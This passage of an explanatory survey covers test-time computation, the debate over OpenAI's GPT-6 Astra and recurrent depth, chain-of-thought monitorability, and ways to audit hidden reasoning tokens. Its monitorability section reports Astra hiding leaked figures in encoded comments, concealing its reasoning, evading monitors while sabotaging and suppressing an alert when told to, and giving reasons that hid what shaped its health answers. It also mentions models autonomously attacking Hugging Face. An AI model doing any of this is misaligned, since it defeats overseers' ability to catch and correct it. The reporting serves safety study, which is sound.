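2. The software runs the code on these inputs and measures how much of the code they reach.
3. It makes altered copies of the code, each with a small deliberate change, and counts how many of them the inputs can tell apart from the original.
4. It combines these results into a score and keeps the best inputs for the next round.

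The search stops when the total score is high enough or the scores stop improving. A single call to a language model then turns the surviving inputs into a test file.

On 48 files from real software projects, the tests written with Llama-70B covered 29.8 per cent of the lines of code, compared with 25.4 per cent for the best of six simpler prompting methods. They covered fewer of the branches (the points where a program can go one way or another), at 16.6 against 17.4 per cent. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the search had no clear advantage, and the fixed rules were enough for about 62 per cent of them.

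The simpler methods used far less computation, so these results don't show whether keeping a record is better than using the same amount of computation on independent attempts. Lalan and colleagues estimate that, on the real projects, each round of model calls took $3.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations and writing the final file took $0.8 \times 10^{15}$. After two such rounds, writing the file, which is all the user needs to see, accounts for about a tenth of the model's arithmetic. Most of these problems took at least three rounds, including the first, which used fixed rules, and the running time rose steeply with the number of rounds.

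### Sampling paths through continuous thoughts

Sampling is harder for models that reason in vectors. Coconut draws no tokens during its continuous thoughts, so the same question always produces the same ones. Wang, Vu and colleagues added randomness with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network's values at each step. They used it only during the six continuous thoughts and tested a GPT-2 version of Coconut on GSM8K:

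| Samples | At least one correct | Majority vote | Best-of-$n$ with a process reward model | Different answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 38.7% | 31.6% | 32.5% | 1.7 |
| 16 | 42.6% | 32.2% | 33.4% | 2.6 |
| 32 | 44.4% | 32.2% | 32.8% | 3.2 |

If the model had a 31 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, 16 samples would include at least one correct answer for 99.7 per cent of questions. The actual figure was 42.6 per cent, so the model gets many questions wrong nearly every time. Among the 16 samples for a question, the correct answer appeared about five times on average and the most common wrong answer about eight times, so voting could do little to improve accuracy.

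Selection gained at most 2.3 points with 16 samples, while perfect selection from the same samples would have gained 11.5. The slight fall from 16 to 32 samples amounts to seven questions and may be chance. The reward models were inaccurate, and only 42 per cent of the cases that the process reward model marked as correct were correct. Wang, Vu and colleagues attribute this to the vectors, which look much the same whether the reasoning is right or wrong. Coconut's training does nothing to separate good reasoning from bad. The researchers also had to build the reward models from Coconut, because no other model can read its vectors.

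More randomness doesn't make parallel sampling of latent reasoning more effective. *GTS* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the best of 32 sampled paths raised the log-odds of the correct answer's first token, compared with the path without randomness. For GPT-2 with written reasoning, ordinary token sampling raised them by 9.94 on average. For Coconut, randomly switching off 10 per cent of the values (dropout) raised them by 1.09. Switching off 50 per cent lowered them by 0.87, so even the best path was on average worse than the one without randomness.

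They therefore trained a small add-on to control the random changes made to hidden states. It uses each hidden state to predict the average direction and spread of the change, and is trained by reinforcement learning while the main model stays fixed. With up to 128 samples, coverage rose faster than with dropout or fixed noise, both for Coconut and for a CODI model with 1 billion parameters. But coverage counts a question as solved if any sample is correct, so a better way to choose among the samples is still needed.

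### Products that run attempts in parallel

Several developers sell parallel reasoning as a special mode, such as Google's Deep Think. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes it as an extension of "parallel thinking time", and Willison (2025) quotes Google's statement that the approach lets Gemini "generate many ideas at once" and revise or combine them. Google does not specify how many in that statement. According to InfoQ (2025), Google also used reinforcement learning to encourage the model to use these longer reasoning paths, and the mode is too slow for ordinary chat.

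In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) credits parallel reasoning for Gemini 3 Deep Think's score of 45.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists 31.1 per cent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Deep Think could also run code in its test, so the difference between the scores doesn't isolate the effect of parallel reasoning.

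OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as the ordinary thinking model run with parallel test-time compute. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations in that setting because it considered the ordinary model's results a strong proxy.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, discloses more. xAI's *Multi Agent*, the documentation for a test version of this feature, says that a request to grok-4.20-multi-agent starts either 4 or 16 agents. A leader agent combines their findings and writes the answer. In some programming interfaces, the developer sets the number through the "reasoning effort" option, where low and medium mean 4 agents, and high and extra high mean 16. A setting that usually makes a model think for longer therefore changes how many agents run.

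The user receives only the leader's tool calls and final response. The other agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs are returned only on request, in encrypted form. xAI bills for every agent's tokens, so the bill includes the parallel work missing from the visible text. But the total doesn't show how the tokens were divided among agents. Sixteen agents with 2,000 tokens each use as many tokens as one agent with 32,000, but the single agent's possible serial depth is 16 times greater. Developers also can't use the usual cap on output tokens with this model.

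### Moving the search into training

Developers can run the search during training and train the model on the selected answers. The simplest version samples many chains for each training question and fine-tunes the model on those whose final answer is correct. Aichberger and colleagues mention STaR, ReST and rejection fine-tuning as earlier methods of this kind.

After such training, the model writes one chain, and its output doesn't show that a search took place. If a model learned to imitate the results of best-of-16 perfectly, its answers would be as good as those of the full procedure for about a sixteenth of the tokens. The developer generates the other chains once, during training, instead of for every question. The developer can also repeat the process, as STaR does. Each round starts from the improved model, so the total change can exceed the limit for a single selection.

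Plain sampling teaches the model nothing about questions on which every chain fails. Aichberger and colleagues' method, DART, therefore starts from a failed chain:

1. The software divides the chain into steps and picks those where the model was least certain of its words, with a preference for early ones.
2. The model writes a deliberately different replacement for one of these steps. Its prompt includes the correct answer, with an instruction not to reveal it.
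3. The model continues from the new step, this time without the correct answer in its prompt.
4. The software keeps the new chain if it ends in the correct answer.

On difficult maths problems that the model had failed at first, DART found correct chains for 37 per cent more problems than plain sampling with the same number of finished chains. It used 39 per cent more resources per attempted problem, so it used nearly the same amount per solved problem. The method also worked without the correct answer in the prompt, which could leak into the replacement step. On 500 maths problems, it recovered 170 failed ones with the answer and 158 without it, compared with 148 when the model resampled individual steps.

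The software checks only the final answer, so some of the chains it keeps may contain faulty reasoning. Aichberger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the selected chains, and the resulting model scored highest in five of six comparisons on MATH-500 and AIME problems. Its largest advantage over plain sampling was 5 points, in a test that counted a problem as solved if any of 33 attempts was correct.

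## What can be known about deployed models

Researchers can count an open model's layers, record its hidden states and read every token it writes. For the closed models that most people use, they must rely on what the developer discloses. In September 2026, outsiders tried to work out how OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, from such disclosures.

### The report about Astra

On 1 September, two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* claimed that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its reasoning. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, attributes the claim to an unnamed source "with knowledge of Astra's development". The source said that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning that it runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token.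 *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis that appeared the next day, adds that The Information compared the design to Huginn's and reported that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, reports that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

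Kahn also writes that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. This is hard to reconcile with Schwethelm and colleagues' scaling experiments, in which each loop required as much arithmetic as a set of separate layers but improved predictions less.

### What a factor of two would guarantee

Pachocki's "depth" is presumably the serial depth of a single forward pass. If so, his figure limits how many sequential steps Astra can compute before it writes a token. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, but the blog Astral Codex Ten uses 120 as a guess, which would give Astra at most 240 effective layers per token. A calculation that needs 1,000 layers in sequence would then take at least five forward passes, and at least four written tokens would have to carry intermediate results between them.

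Even so, Astra could have up to twice the serial depth of GPT-4 for the same number of written tokens, and a token count would not show the difference.

The figure is a ratio to an undisclosed number, and Pachocki didn't say whether he was counting layers or elementary operations. It doesn't limit total computation, because wider layers or extra positions for each token would add arithmetic without adding depth. It also doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

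A small increase in depth could also matter more than it appears to. The same analysis cites research on how long a task a model can complete without writing any reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. In that research, the time doubled whenever the number of layers grew by a factor of 1.3. Doubling the layers would therefore give

$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 1.3} \approx 2.6 \text{ doublings,}$$

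or about a sixfold increase in task length. The post warns that several other differences between the models could have influenced this estimate, and that loops probably help less than separate layers do.

People also disagree about how much hidden depth is too much. Fabien Roger has proposed that a model relies mainly on text if no path of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses readable words. He puts one forward pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so such a model could loop 250 times without crossing his threshold. Geoffrey Irving, who consulted experts on circuit complexity, considers limits of this kind far too generous and argues that a limit on depth gives real protection only if it is very low. The proofs support him more for problems that can be solved in parallel, since a 60-layer model might have enough depth to combine about a billion shuffles, than for problems in which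 every step has to wait for the previous one.

### A precedent or just more layers

Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning, with technical specifications.

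In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

The usual reply is that extra loops resemble extra layers. Astral Codex Ten argues that a looped model is no harder to monitor than an ordinary model with as many separate layers, which nobody would have objected to. By this argument, a model that runs 32 layers twice should be no harder to monitor than one that runs 64 layers once. Developers have added layers for years, and outsiders could not tell whether a competitor had done so again.

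This reply works for a fixed number of loops, but that number may be easy to change. In an ordinary model, more layers make pretraining slower and more expensive, and the depth is fixed once training ends. A developer might train a looped model with a few loops and increase the number later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calls this a possible "dial". He asks whether OpenAI could run Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and whether the answers would improve. He also asks whether the design makes it natural to add far more loops in future models.

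Published looped models differ in how many loops they can use. Huginn can use 64, but Ouro's score on olympiad problems fell by almost half when it ran eight loops instead of four. The largest looped models also tend to use fewer loops. The analysis gives 32 on average for Huginn (3.5 billion parameters), four for Ouro, and two for Loopie (20 billion parameters). This comparison comes from a summary that the author had an AI model write, and the author had not read most of the papers.

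If Pachocki's figure is accurate, Astra's present depth is therefore no more worrying than the same depth in an ordinary model. The design might still make much greater depth practical, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how Astra's performance changes with the number of loops.

### What OpenAI measured

Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor, usually another language model, can detect undesirable behaviour from what a model writes and does. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The details are in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

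In the first set of tests, OpenAI did nothing to encourage Astra to hide its reasoning. Some tests put a hint in the task and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced the answer. Others asked whether the model had followed a particular method, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. OpenAI varied what the monitor could read:

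| Monitor reads | Astra's result compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the drop for chains of thought came from their length. Astra wrote shorter chains than Sol and more often left them empty or nearly empty, so the monitor had less to read. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the gap largely closed on some tasks but remained on two. In one of those two, which used health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave an apparently independent reason for them.

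The improvement from actions alone is partly misleading. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. Astra got the better monitorability score because it hid the leak less skilfully.

In a second set of tests, OpenAI asked the models to control or conceal their reasoning, for example by alternating upper- and lower-case letters throughout the chain of thought. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, against 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. This ability is undesirable because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide it.

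In another example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Those tokens are unrelated to the question, so they are as uninformative to a reader as filler dots. But Astra probably only had to recall one fact, so the example doesn't show that it can do long reasoning while writing unrelated text, and OpenAI found no evidence that it can.

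OpenAI also told Astra to commit sabotage without a monitor noticing, such as switching off monitoring during an ordinary coding task. Astra evaded monitors that saw only the chain of thought much more often than Sol did. It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that could see everything, although it sometimes prevented OpenAI's production system from raising its most urgent alert. These tests measure what Astra can do when told to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

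In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought sometimes made the chain disproportionately short. A model's token count can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to the problem's difficulty.

The trend seems to have continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the blogger thezvi quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

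### Whether the loops caused it

None of these results shows that recurrence made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the increase in Astra's control over its chain of thought. It found that this control grew during reinforcement learning and went along with a greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only the model's control over its chain of thought. It doesn't address whether extra depth helps Astra solve problems without writing, which is where loops would be most likely to matter. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that Astra seems able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". OpenAI also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which suggest that the tasks the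 model can complete without written reasoning may have become about ten times longer.

Pachocki's figure doesn't rule out that depth caused much of this gain. "Within a factor of two" covers anything from half to twice GPT-4's depth, so Astra could be almost four times as deep as Sol. By the estimate for ordinary layers, a tenfold gain would take only about 2.4 times the depth. But the two models could just as well have the same depth, and then training would have to explain the whole gain.

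Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, discusses the question in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) and prefers an explanation that doesn't involve loops. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, he argues that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need less text. He points out that Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

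This plausibly explains the shorter chains, but not why Astra was harder to monitor on some tasks even at equal length. OpenAI could test the effect of recurrence more directly by training two otherwise similar models, one with loops and one without, and comparing how easy they are to monitor.

### Who receives the reports

Pachocki had co-written a warning about this problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes readable reasoning as a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. It gives two reasons why a model might reason in text. Some tasks are too hard to do without writing, and models may tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. OpenAI's findings suggest that both reasons have become weaker in Astra.

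The position paper recommended that developers evaluate monitorability and report the results. In the European Union, developers file these results with the AI Office under a code of practice, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The AI Office is a regulator, so the public may not see what developers file.

OpenAI still describes monitorability as part of its safety process, with evaluations during training and before deployment (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 18 November 2026). As far as is publicly known, it has not said how many loops Astra uses.

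Even less is known about other developers' closed models. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, an article on the Turkish news site Mynet, repeats a claim from The Information, by way of TechCrunch, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed recurrent depth. The claim is third-hand, and even if it is true, the companies may not use the technique. Neither company is known to have published a depth figure for its closed models.

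### Paying for text that nobody outside can read

Providers report the number of reasoning tokens with every response, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't show those tokens in full, so the customer has to trust the count. If a model writes 2,000 hidden reasoning tokens and the provider reports 3,000, the customer pays 50% more for the reasoning and can't tell from the answer. A provider could also inflate the bill while reporting the correct count, by making the model write useless text.

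Some providers offer summaries of a model's reasoning, but customers can't tell from a summary's length how long the original reasoning was. A 100-word summary could describe 1,000 tokens of reasoning or 10,000.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed CoIn to check the count while keeping the text secret. It relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from some data and that changes if the data changes. The check works as follows:

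1. The provider turns each hidden token into a vector and calculates a hash of it.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash remains. It gives this last hash to an independent auditor, which fixes the contents of the whole tree.
3. The auditor picks some tokens at random. For each one, the provider supplies the vector and the neighbouring hashes on the way up the tree.
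4. The auditor recalculates the final hash. If it doesn't match, the provider has changed something.

The tree lets the auditor check one of 4,096 tokens with only 12 neighbouring hashes, because $\log_2 4{,}096 = 12$.

Hashes alone can't detect padding that the provider added before it built the tree. CoIn therefore also checks relevance by comparing the vectors of sampled tokens with the passage they come from, and passages with the final answer. Random or unrelated text should match poorly. The researchers report that CoIn detected up to 94.7 per cent of inflated counts.

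That is the best result. An audit's usefulness also depends on how often it accuses honest providers. If one response in 100 were inflated, and an auditor caught 94.7 per cent of those but also flagged 5 per cent of the honest ones, only about 16 per cent of the flagged responses would be inflated. CoIn also requires the provider's cooperation, since only the provider has the hidden tokens.

PALACE, a method from some of the same researchers, works without that cooperation. It trains a model to predict the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer, adjusting for subjects such as maths, programming and medicine. If the provider bills for far more tokens than predicted, the customer has a reason to question the bill.

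A predicted token count for a single request is weak evidence of overbilling, because the same model may write a short chain on one attempt and a long one on the next. Averaging over many requests reduces this error. If individual predictions are typically off by 50 per cent in either direction, the average error over 400 independent requests is about $50 / \sqrt{400} = 2.5$ per cent, so a bill inflated by 20 per cent would stand out. Averaging doesn't help if the predictor is consistently too high or too low. Length-penalty training can halve a model's chains without changing its answers, so a predictor fitted before such an update would greatly overestimate token counts afterwards and could miss inflated bills.

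### A correct count is still a proxy

A more basic objection, from a May 2026 critique, is that these audits verify a proxy for the computation instead of the computation itself. Even if every hidden token is real, the provider could have used a smaller model than advertised, or run a looped model for two loops instead of four, without changing the token count.

CoIn's relevance check doesn't measure useful work either. It would probably accept a model that restates the question five times, because the repeated text is on topic, and reject a row of dots, even though dots can help some models calculate an answer.

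PALACE has a similar limitation because it learns what token counts are normal for a model. If most of a model's chains contain 1,000 unnecessary tokens, PALACE's predictions will include them. An audit can then confirm that a customer was charged for the usual number of tokens, but not that those tokens were needed.

### What an outsider can check

The difference between open and closed models is large for all three quantities:

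| | Open model on the user's own machine | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | The user can count them | The provider reports a total, and the user can count only the visible text |
| Depth per token | The user can calculate it from the design | The developer may disclose it; for Astra, there is only a ratio to GPT-4 |
| Number of attempts | The user sets it | Some providers disclose it; xAI says 4 or 16 agents, while Google gives no number for Deep Think |

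As with xAI's agents, readers can't tell from a billed total how many attempts the tokens came from. Response times are some further evidence, since a model that takes longer has had more time to compute. But a slow answer could be due to a long chain of thought, many loops, a busy server or a wait for a search tool. Parallel attempts add little to the waiting time, so a quick answer doesn't rule them out.

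An outsider could learn more by testing what a model can do without written reasoning and comparing successive versions. OpenAI ran such tests on Astra but has no current plans to offer customers a setting that turns reasoning off completely. Customers can ask for an immediate answer, but they can't verify that the model wrote nothing before it.

Some organisations get better access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. It compared Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.5's rather than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because it had not had access to Sol's chains of thought. An evaluator who can read the raw chain can count its tokens and judge whether they are relevant to the problem. To check the depth of computation behind each token, the evaluator would also need to know the model's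 design and how many loops it ran.

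## Other ways to measure how much a model computes

An audit of hidden reasoning tokens can confirm how many tokens a model wrote, but not how much it computed for each one. Several other measures track computation more closely, but some require access that customers don't have, and none shows how much of the computation contributed to the answer.

### Tokens processed and FLOPs

The simplest improvement is to count every token the model reads or writes, including the prompt and all parallel chains. A customer can get most of this total from the bill. But a token counts the same whether it comes from a small model or a large one, and whether it passes through one loop or four.

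FLOPs account for both differences. Lee and colleagues use a formula that also depends on a token's position. If the token has $L$ tokens of context, it takes

$$f(L) = 2N_{\text{active}} + 4\, n_{\text{layers}}\, n_{\text{heads}}\, d_{\text{head}}\, L$$

operations. The first term is the $2N$ rule, and the second is attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which compare positions separately, and each head works with vectors of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers. For every position in the context, a head multiplies and adds once per number to compare the new token with the stored key, and once more to collect the stored value. That makes four operations per number.

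Take a model with 60 layers, 37 billion active parameters, and 56 heads of 128 numbers each. Its attention term is $4 \times 60 \times 56 \times 128 \times L$, or about $1.72 \times 10^6$ operations for each token of context:

| Context length | Parameters | Attention | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.4 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^9 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 7.4 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^10 | 19% |
| 43,000 | 7.4 × 10^10 | 7.4 × 10^10 | 50% |
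| 200,000 | 7.4 × 10^10 | 3.4 × 10^11 | 82% |

The two terms are equal at about 43,000 tokens. The first section's figure of 86,000 is consistent with this because it is an average over a whole text, in which a token has on average half the text before it. The attention term is smaller for models whose layers read only a window of recent tokens.

For short chains, then, attention accounts for little of the computation. Aichberger and colleagues estimate that it took about a tenth of the arithmetic in their experiments, where chains had at most 4,096 tokens. With the same number of chains, DART took more computation than plain sampling in those experiments, mainly because its extra prompts and planning notes made it process 43 per cent more tokens. In Lee and colleagues' tests of early stopping, the intermediate answers added 45 to 85 per cent to the token count and 43 to 83 per cent to the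 FLOPs. Within one model and at moderate lengths, a full token count is a good substitute for FLOPs.

Comparing the computation of models of different sizes requires counting arithmetic operations (FLOPs), because a larger model usually does more arithmetic per token. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, trained models of several sizes to answer either directly or after written reasoning. On open-ended maths questions, a 3-billion-parameter model that reasoned scored 55.4 per cent, while a 14-billion-parameter model without the reasoning training scored 53.6. But reasoning made answers 7 to 15 times as long. If the smaller model writes seven times as much as the larger one, it does $3 \times 7 / 14 = 1.5$ times as much arithmetic. At equal FLOPs, models without reasoning training were at or near the best available accuracy in most cases. Reasoning was competitive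 mainly on open-ended tasks and in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

FLOPs can also measure the computation of models that write no reasoning. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that solve puzzles by updating a hidden state. A completed sudoku has 81 cells however long the model works on it, so the length of the output doesn't measure the computation. In one comparison, a model that ran the same updates for longer solved 87.9 per cent of the puzzles, using 0.38 trillion operations per puzzle. When it was restarted with tentative digits filled in, or with the puzzle in an equivalent form, it solved 99.8 per cent, using 1.12 trillion.

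Anyone can calculate FLOPs for an open model. For a closed one, they would need to know the number of active parameters, the number of loops and how much text the provider reused from a cache. Even an exact FLOP count doesn't show which steps had to wait for others.

### Serial depth

Serial depth does show that, and anyone who knows a model's design can calculate an upper limit on its serial depth. The limit is usually loose because nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as a large network.

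Depth behaves very differently from FLOPs as the context grows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of one forward pass of Gemma 3 27B at no more than

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

elementary steps for a text of $T$ tokens. Doubling the text adds 20 steps, or less than 0.2 per cent, although it doubles the arithmetic that attention does for the last token. The reason is that the model can add up contributions from many positions in pairs.

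The measured depth of a model's unwritten computation also depends on which intermediate results count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a diffusion language model, produces intermediate drafts before its final text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its unwritten depth at up to 608,016 steps if the drafts are unreadable and up to 23,571 if they are readable. The limit for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, is 21,235. DiffusionGemma's limit is therefore about 29 times or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model, depending on whether the drafts count as readable.

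Sheffield and colleagues define a readable token in a way that settles some of these cases. Their definition excludes new tokens that had no meaning in pretraining and sums of several tokens' vectors. Even a strong length penalty does not change their measure.

### Time, energy and money

Anyone can time a model's response. Response time often reflects serial depth better than it reflects FLOPs, because a model reads its prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time. Zhu and Wang therefore plan to record the time to the first token separately from the time spent writing. Both times also depend on the hardware, the software and the number of other requests.

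Energy is harder to measure, because someone has to read the machine's power sensors. Hardware, serving software and batching all affect the result. If a processor uses 7,000 joules in ten seconds while it answers 50 requests together, each request's share is 140 joules, but a single request running alone would use far more. Zhu and Wang plan to make all their measurements on one machine, and they don't infer energy from token counts. They also point out that a limit on reasoning tokens doesn't cap time or energy.

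Price is the measure customers know best. It puts models of different sizes on a common scale and can include search tools and other services. But it also reflects profit margins, discounts and competition, so if a provider halves its prices, $100 buys twice the computation.

Some evaluations cap money or time. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, set limits of $300 or 72 hours per problem for runs on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Running 16 agents in parallel costs about 16 times as much per hour as running one but takes no more time, so the spending limit restricts how widely a system can search. The time limit restricts how many steps a system can take in sequence, though faster hardware allows more steps in the same 72 hours.

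### The deep-thinking ratio

The measures so far count all the arithmetic or time alike. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, try to identify the tokens for which a model used most of its depth. Their method tracks each token's prediction through the layers:

1. The software applies the logit lens to the hidden state after every layer, which gives a probability for each possible next token.
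2. It compares each layer's probabilities with the final layer's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, measured in bits, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common.
3. The token settles at the first layer where this distance is 0.5 or less. If the final layer is certain that the next token is "13", an earlier layer reaches this threshold when it gives "13" a probability of about 30 per cent.
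4. A token counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles at least 85 per cent of the way up the stack. In a model with 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later.

If $c_t$ is the layer at which token $t$ settles, the deep-thinking ratio of a text with $T$ tokens is

$$\text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[c_t \geq \lceil 0.85\, n_{\text{layers}} \rceil\right]$$

where the bracket is 1 for a deep-thinking token and 0 for any other. A prediction that comes close to the final one, moves away and returns counts as settled at its first approach.

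In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after "+" or "=" settled late. The answer "13" settled earlier once the model had written it before. We would expect this if late settling reflects the work of finding a result, because repeating a result takes less work.

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on four maths and science benchmarks. They sorted the answers into five equal groups by their ratio, and correlated the groups' ratios with their accuracy. They did the same for token counts and for measures of the model's confidence:

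| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty, the best confidence measure | 0.605 |
| Number of tokens | −0.594 |

The ratio correlated positively with accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. But each correlation is based on only five averages, so it shows the direction of the trend much better than its size. If accuracy rose from 60 to 62 per cent in even steps across evenly spaced groups, the correlation would be 1, even though the ratio would barely help predict whether any one answer was correct. The ratio's lead over token counts is also smaller than it looks, because simply preferring shorter answers would give a correlation of 0.594.

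Think@n uses the ratio to choose among parallel chains. The model starts 48 chains, and after 50 tokens the software keeps the half with the highest ratios. It runs these to the end and takes a vote among their answers. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7 per cent with this method, using 155,400 tokens per problem. With a vote among all 48 chains, it scored 92.7 per cent and used 307,600 tokens per problem.

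Most of the saving comes from dropping half the chains early, and any rule for choosing which chains to drop would give that saving. The main comparison doesn't include a vote among a random half, which might score about as well as the full vote. The 2-point gain is also less than one problem on a 30-problem test, and the paper elsewhere reports 90.0 per cent for the same full vote.

Calculating the ratio also takes computation. With a hidden state of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of 150,000, applying the lens to 59 intermediate layers takes $59 \times 2 \times 7{,}168 \times 150{,}000 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token, more than the 60-layer model in the example uses to write the token. Think@n avoids most of this computation by measuring only 50 tokens per chain. The method also requires access to the hidden states, so customers can't use it on closed models.

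### Does the ratio measure work or difficulty?

Every token passes through all the layers, even tokens that settle early, so the ratio doesn't measure the amount of arithmetic. A token may also settle late because the choice between several words is close, rather than because the model is doing a calculation.

The ratio doesn't simply track the difficulty of the question either. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a measure of difficulty should correlate negatively with accuracy, but the ratio correlates positively. This may be because it measures how dense the text is. Boizard and colleagues found that wrong answers had chains 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones, and that smaller models often filled them with dead ends and restatements of the problem. Stock phrases settle early and lower the ratio, so a low ratio may partly reflect a long, repetitive chain.

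Two other results fit this explanation. GPT-OSS had higher ratios at its lower reasoning settings, so the ratio can't be used to compare effort across settings. The ratio over the first 50 tokens also predicted success as well as the ratio over the whole chain, though chains averaged about 6,400 tokens. The ratio over those 50 tokens can't be measuring the work done in the rest of the chain.

The ratio can also miss useful work, because it tracks only the prediction of the next token. When a model writes a row of dots, the next dot is easy to predict, so the prediction probably settles early. But the transplants in DeepSeek V3 showed that hidden states at such positions can hold results that the model uses later.

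The length of a model's chain of thought is weakly related to a problem's difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared the length of five reasoning models' chains with the time people took on the same abstract puzzles. The models tended to write longer chains for puzzles that took people longer, but the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30.

No one seems to have independently replicated the deep-thinking ratio results. The study of looped models described earlier counted how many times the top-ranked token changed between loops, a related measure, and found almost no link with problem difficulty. A good test of the ratio would compare correct and wrong answers to the same question at the same length, so that neither difficulty nor length could explain the result. Researchers could also check whether the ratio rises with the number of steps in sums where that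 number is known.

### How much a model can do without writing

Researchers can also measure what a model can do when it has to answer immediately. The estimates in the debate over Astra express this as the time a person would need to do the task. That unit is easy to understand, but it doesn't translate directly into computation, because a model may recall in one pass a fact that a person would have to look up.

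Counting steps avoids this problem. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a model a list of keys, and the model has to look up a number for each key and add the numbers. The researchers looked for the longest list on which a model was right at least 80 per cent of the time. Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could each handle at most six keys without written reasoning, and considerably more with it.

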